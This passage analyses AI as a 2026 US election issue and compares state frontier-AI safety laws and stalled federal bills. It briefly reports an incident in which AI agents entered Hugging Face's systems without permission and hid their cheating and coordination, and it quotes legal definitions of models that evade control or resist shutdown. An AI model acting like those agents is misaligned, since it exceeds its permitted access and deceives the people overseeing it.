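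Some candidates talked about AI themselves. Rutinel made his work on state AI laws central to his campaign. Annie Andrews, who beat Graham in South Carolina, called her opponent "Data Center Darline" and promised more protection for children online and phone-free schools. These campaigns are better tests of AI as an election issue, but neither depended on voters fearing extinction.

### What did voters reject?

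Voters had their most direct say on data centres in local ballot measures. They went against the industry in 40 of 41 measures across ten states, with the one exception in Harwood, North Dakota. Bloomberg counts 43 cities that voted for restrictions, presumably by a slightly different definition. The Cato Institute objects that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, and that some imposed bans or moratoriums while others only required approval or changed zoning rules. Local activists also tend to force a vote where they expect to win, so the 41 places aren't a fair sample of the country. Still, such a high success rate suggests the opposition was strong wherever it organised.

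Many people on the winning side think the same anger decided races for Congress. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, quote Bores calling an alliance with the worst parts of the AI industry "kryptonite for a campaign". They name at least six Democrats who used data centres against Republicans and won, including Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa, the new governor of Texas. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, also concludes that opposition to data centres helped Democrats in important races. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, agreed that the issue had turned voters away from her party and said the promise to beat China "did not resonate at all" where it needed to. Her view deserves some weight because it doesn't favour her own party, though as a lobbyist for technology clients she may also want Republicans to pay more attention to the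 subject.

The Cato Institute thinks the economy dominated the election and that AI decided few votes. Issue rankings in national polls support this, as does the fact that Democrats also won in places where data centres were not prominent. *Hindustan Times* attributes the Democratic wave to disapproval of the economy and of Trump's performance. A list of Democrats who attacked data centres and won is weak evidence against this view, because in a wave nearly any list of Democrats in close races would contain many winners.

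Exit-poll figures cited by the Cato Institute also suggest that nearby data-centre construction did not make AI much more important to voters. In Ohio and Texas, where many data centres are being built, 55% and 57% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, compared with 56% nationally. But statewide averages could hide strong feelings in the few counties where companies are building, and anger could have spread well beyond those counties.

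A better test would compare the swing towards the Democrats since 2024 in similar districts where the Democratic candidate did and did not attack data centres. If the swings were equal, the issue probably did little to help. If candidates who attacked them gained two or three points more, that could have decided close races, even if the economy caused most of the national swing. The two readings are therefore more compatible than they sound, because an issue that matters little nationally can still decide a few seats.

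None of this settles whether AI safety won votes. Brad Carson, who helps lead Public First, told Politico that the issue's appeal to voters would be a test for politicians in 2028, but he concluded from Graham's defeat that "being pro-data center can't help you". Jon Ossoff of Georgia came closer to the extinction argument in his victory speech, saying that technology billionaires were building bunkers while warning of human extinction. He won his Senate race decisively, but forecasters had already rated it likely Democratic in October.

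## What became law, what stalled, and which argument survived in the text

Scott Wiener, one of the new members of Congress whom Public First supported, wrote two bills on catastrophic AI risk as a California state senator. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later. New York and Illinois have since adopted much of SB 53's wording, so three states now have laws on catastrophic risk from frontier models, but Congress has not passed one. None of the states' definitions of catastrophic risk uses the word "extinction".

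### How extinction became a number of casualties

A court would struggle to decide whether a company had endangered humanity, but it can count the dead and injured. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) therefore covered "critical harm", which meant any of the following:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure;
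- the same level of harm from a model that acted with little human supervision and did something that would be a crime if a person did it;
- other grave harms of comparable severity.

The bill gave no number for "mass casualties", but SB 53 does. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

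California settled on a threshold of 50 people late in the drafting. The July 2025 draft still set it at 100, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. New York's RAISE Act also set it at 100 when legislators passed the bill that June, ASIS International reported, but the threshold there is now 50 too. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the Illinois definition "virtually identical" to California's and New York's.

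| | SB 1047 (California, vetoed) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act as amended (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casualties | "Mass casualties" | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
| Damage | $500 million | More than $1 billion | Same | Same |
| Biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | Indirectly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
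| Ban on release if the risk is unreasonable | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ability to shut models down | Required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
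| In force | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |

Extinction and a nerve-gas attack that injured 51 people would both meet the 50-casualty test, and a developer's duties are the same for both. Because the text uses the words "foreseeable and material", legislators did not have to choose a probability, which Narayanan and Kapoor say nobody can justify. Each company sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

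The single-incident requirement excludes harm that builds up slowly. If chatbots contributed to 60 suicides in 60 different homes, the deaths would not count as a catastrophe under any of the three laws. A gradual loss of human influence over the economy would not count either, though some people who worry about existential risk consider it as bad as a sudden takeover.

Of the three arguments for making AI a national priority, the pathogen argument survived best. Biological weapons appear in all four definitions, and the phrase "expert-level assistance" is close to Amodei's 2023 warning to the Senate. The state laws also exclude information already available elsewhere in a similar form, which is roughly the idea of uplift. SB 53's opening findings list "biological attacks" alongside hacking and loss of control. The matching finding in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and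 Education (RAISE) Act* mentions catastrophic risks but gives no examples.

In 2024, SB 1047 covered loss of control only through crimes by poorly supervised models and a catch-all clause. SB 53, from 2025, covers evasion of control directly. This put the central fear of the extinction argument into law, but SB 53's duties are much lighter than SB 1047's.

Little of the case against autonomous weapons made it into the three laws. All three exclude "lawful activity of the federal government", so they do not cover the Pentagon's lawful use of a weapon that selects its own targets. Even without that exclusion, they would probably not cover a cheap drone, because its software would not come from a frontier model.

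### What companies must do

SB 53 requires large developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved in them. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The state can fine a company for breaking its plan or making misleading statements about it.

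A company with a lax plan can therefore comply more easily than one with a strict plan. The fines are also small: $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. Under SB 1047, a developer that spent $100 million on computing power to train a model could have faced a $10 million penalty for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

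The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how narrow SB 53's reporting duty is. The law was already in force, but most of its definition of a "critical safety incident" requires death, injury or damage on a catastrophic scale, and there is no sign that the attack caused any. The rest covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that the agents tried to hide their cheating and coordination. OpenAI may therefore have had to report the attack, but a lawyer could argue either way. SB 1047 would have fitted the case better, because its list of incidents included a model acting "other than at the request of a user" if this increased the risk of critical harm.

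New York's law is slightly stricter than California's. Companies must describe their plans "in detail", file a disclosure statement with a new state office, and help pay the office's running costs. Illinois went further, becoming the third state to pass such a law and the first to require independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Auditors there will check whether a company complies with the law and its own plan. This should reveal when a company breaks its commitments, but it won't improve a weak plan.

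### Why Newsom vetoed one bill and signed the other

The California Assembly passed SB 1047 by 41 votes to 9, Fortune (2024) reported. Outside groups in California can formally sponsor a bill, which usually means they proposed it and helped draft it. One of SB 1047's sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the organisation behind the 2023 extinction statement. Hinton, Bengio and Musk supported the bill, while OpenAI, Google, Meta and former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi opposed it.

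Opponents feared that the bill would make developers liable for what other people did with their models, and that this would discourage open release. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee responded in its analysis that the shutdown requirement applied only to models the developer controlled. It called risk assessments and a ban on release in extreme cases "the bare minimum" that Californians should expect. But the duty to take reasonable care covered copies that other people had modified, so a company releasing an open model had some reason to worry.

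In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He thought this could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

SB 53's lighter duties are a better explanation for why Newsom signed it than the reasons he gave for vetoing SB 1047. SB 53 contains no general duty of care, no ban on release and no requirement to be able to shut a model down. Its July 2025 draft would have required audits from 2030, but the final law does not. His reasons for the veto apply to SB 53 as well. It also covers only models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, places its heaviest duties on companies with high revenue, and takes no more account of where people use a model than SB 1047 did.

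Newsom also had political cover to sign SB 53. After vetoing SB 1047, he convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* describes SB 53 as an attempt to put those recommendations into law, so a second veto would have meant rejecting advice he had asked for. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that the report "perhaps gave the green light" to Wiener.

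Industry opposition was weaker too. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and the trade group TechNet said it would oppose the bill unless legislators amended it. Supporters included Tech Oversight California and the Little Hoover Commission, an independent state oversight body, according to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*. The duties, the opposition and the governor's advice all changed together, so it is hard to say which mattered most.

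New York followed a similar path in a single bill. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December only after legislators agreed to change it. She wrote that the bill as passed would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments of March 2026 removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, the bill's sponsors accused "tech lobbyists and venture capitalists" of spending millions to kill or weaken it. The industry also complained that the bill was vague, so Hochul's stated reason doesn't rule out the industry's influence.

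By 2026 the lighter model was easy to pass. The Illinois House approved SB 315 by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to NBC News figures quoted by anintent.pages.dev (2026). The aggregator particlenews.pages.dev reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, although trade groups criticised it. Frontier developers will apparently accept an audit of promises they wrote themselves, but their support for the bill gives little indication of whether they would accept a ban on release.

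### Three years of talks in Congress

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, wanted bipartisan legislation on AI. In 2023 he held nine closed "AI Insight Forums", where technology executives and others briefed senators. A 2024 report from the working group he led recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on AI development and safeguards, according to an AP article carried by WFTV. Bills on deceptive election material, high-risk systems and personal data all failed.

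Hickok and Rotenberg argue in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (2026) that secrecy contributed to this failure because neither the press nor the public could follow the proposals. They had asked Schumer for open hearings at the time, so they are defending their own advice. Schumer blames Republicans for leaving the negotiations. Later public hearings didn't produce a law on catastrophic risk either, so secrecy was probably not the main obstacle.

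By summer 2026, the Congress that ends in January 2027 had passed only one AI law, which prohibits sharing AI-generated deepfakes and "revenge porn", according to Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status*. In June, Trump issued an executive order creating a voluntary system for vetting advanced models. Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were already working on a bill about catastrophic risk. On 29 July, Commerce Committee Chair Ted Cruz postponed the session to amend and vote on AI bills because the parties had not reached an agreement.

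The talks became much more urgent after Coxon's resignation on 8 September. Two days later, Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported that senators might introduce the bill within a week. The main proposals, as told by Senate aides and lobbyists to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), were as follows:

- Developers would have a duty of care, meaning that they must take reasonable steps to prevent catastrophe.
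- The commerce secretary could demand proof of those steps and send government auditors to test models.
- The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in a federal court.
- States could no longer enforce their own laws on certain risks from AI models.

The duty of care and the power to block a release resemble the parts of SB 1047 that Newsom rejected. Two years after his veto, a Republican majority leader was negotiating over them. Cruz described the aim as preventing biological or nuclear threats (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*), so he too cited concrete dangers rather than extinction.

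Negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests and how far the bill should go. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts. Cruz, who also blocked a bill to create an AI Safety Board, told reporters in late September that the two sides still had not agreed and that he was "frustrated". Everett and Gold (2026) described the talks as "at a standstill" in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Cruz said the committee could now act only between the election and the start of the new Congress.

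Trump would probably have vetoed even an agreed bill. On 14 September he said the government already had the powers it needed. He also wrote that no industry's leaders had ever asked for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

### One federal standard or fifty state laws

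Companies say that a single federal law would save them from complying with many different state laws, which Levi and colleagues call an "emerging patchwork". There is also a safety argument for a national standard, because federal agencies hold the classified knowledge needed to test whether a model helps with nuclear or biological weapons, and only the federal government can negotiate with other countries.

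The state laws are so far more alike than the word "patchwork" suggests. Three states define catastrophic risk almost identically and place their main duties on the same large companies. The laws differ mainly in deadlines, fees and audits. California and New York also let officials accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule, so Congress could simplify reporting without overriding either state.

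Opponents of preemption fear that Congress will set a weak standard and forbid states from setting a stronger one. They can point out that every binding rule on catastrophic risk in the United States has come from a state. A strict law in one large state can also change what companies do everywhere, because running one safety programme may be easier than running several.

Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act as a compromise that would make the federal standard a minimum, overriding only weaker state laws, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. That should satisfy most of the safety groups and parents who opposed her original bill. But it would give companies much less relief, since states could still demand more. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not yet agreed to the changes.

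### The voluntary accord and the proposed ban

On 29 September, the day news of the stalled talks appeared, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, according to NDTV Profit. They promised to maintain internal controls, hire an outside auditor and set up a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

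The accord let companies show concern without a new law, and gave Trump an answer to critics who said he was doing nothing. Legislators who want binding rules may now have a harder time convincing colleagues that they are urgent. California could still enforce some of the promises, because it can fine a company for breaking any that the company writes into the risk plan the state requires.

Sanders and Casar propose binding law instead of a voluntary accord. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would have a new federal agency monitor frontier models, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. The announcement from Sanders's Senate office compares the bill's prison terms with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. It also makes the pathogen argument, warning that AI could help develop bioweapons that kill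 tens of millions of people.

Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists some of the abilities the bill uses to define superintelligence, including speeding up AI research, entering secured systems without permission and continuing to run when a person tries to shut the system down. OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems without permission, so if one such ability is enough to meet the definition, the ban might already apply to existing models. Supporters may welcome that, but it makes the bill much harder for moderates to support.

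Ro Khanna, a California Democrat and co-sponsor, plans another bill that may come closer than any other to writing extinction risk into law. It would make it a crime, under the heading "crimes against humanity", to deploy AI models that destroy civilian populations. Nobody could enforce that penalty if civilisation had ended, so the bill's practical effect would come from its other provisions, which would ban models capable of self-improvement until federal safeguards exist.

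### Where Congress stood in early December 2026

Democrats will take over both chambers in January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They will be able to hold hearings, issue subpoenas and choose which bills reach a vote, but they would need at least four Republicans to reach the usual 60 votes in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so even if every Democrat agreed, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

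Democrats also disagree about which committee should do the work. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado proposed a select committee on AI, and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland wanted one covering both chambers. Supporters of a select committee say AI touches too many subjects for any existing committee. Lau and colleagues note that several incoming House chairs have lobbied against a select panel to protect their authority. On 1 December Senate Democrats re-elected Schumer as leader over Van Hollen, and Schumer has not said what he thinks of the idea. A select committee without the power to send bills to the full chamber could investigate the companies, but existing committees would still decide which bills reached the full chamber.

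Cruz said that taking AI away from his committee "makes no sense". He will lose the chair in January, but he hopes the parties will find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk". His support could bring the few Republican votes that an ordinary Senate bill needs. In return, he would probably want the bill to override state laws, as the September draft did, and many Democrats oppose that.

Trump has maintained that AI needs little regulation, but Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* reports that he earlier said he favoured kill switches. He might therefore sign a narrow bill such as Lieu's, which has a Republican co-author. A duty of care looks much less likely while he is president, so states may act first, especially the six where Democrats have just won full control of the government.

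### Which events can advocates claim?

Advocacy came before almost every event in this record, but that alone doesn't make it a cause. The table lists it as a documented cause only if the record shows the link, for example because an advocacy group sponsored a bill or legislators said they were responding to the advocacy. It is a plausible cause if it came at the right time and could have mattered, but other explanations could also account for the event. An event is listed as a coincidence if it had already begun or had other, sufficient causes. Each judgement covers only the advocacy named in the row, so a different campaign might still have influenced the event.

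| Event | Advocacy in question | Judgement | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's legislature passes SB 1047, 2024 | Safety groups | Documented | They sponsored the bill |
| SB 53 becomes law, 2025 | Safety groups | Documented, with another cause | They sponsored it, but the governor's experts shaped its content |
| Senate removes the moratorium on state AI laws, 2025 | Alliance of left and right | Plausible | Governors and state legislators also objected, and the compromise had collapsed |
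| New York passes the RAISE Act, 2025 | Safety groups; Hinton and Bengio | Plausible | They campaigned for it, but nothing shows whose votes they changed |
| Illinois passes SB 315, 2026 | Safety groups | Plausible | Two leading developers supported it, and other states had already acted |
| Members of Congress call for action, September 2026 | Coxon's warning | Documented for the timing | Several members referred to it |
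| Senate talks on catastrophic risk begin, 2026 | Coxon's warning | Coincidence | They began before he resigned |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Industry leaders' calls for a slowdown | Plausible | It came 17 days after Amodei's essay, but Trump also wanted to avoid a law |
| New federal policy on DNA screening, November 2026 | The June 2026 open letter | Coincidence | Trump had ordered the policy in May 2025 |
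| Democrats win Congress, November 2026 | Warnings about extinction | Coincidence | The economy and Trump's unpopularity can explain the swing |
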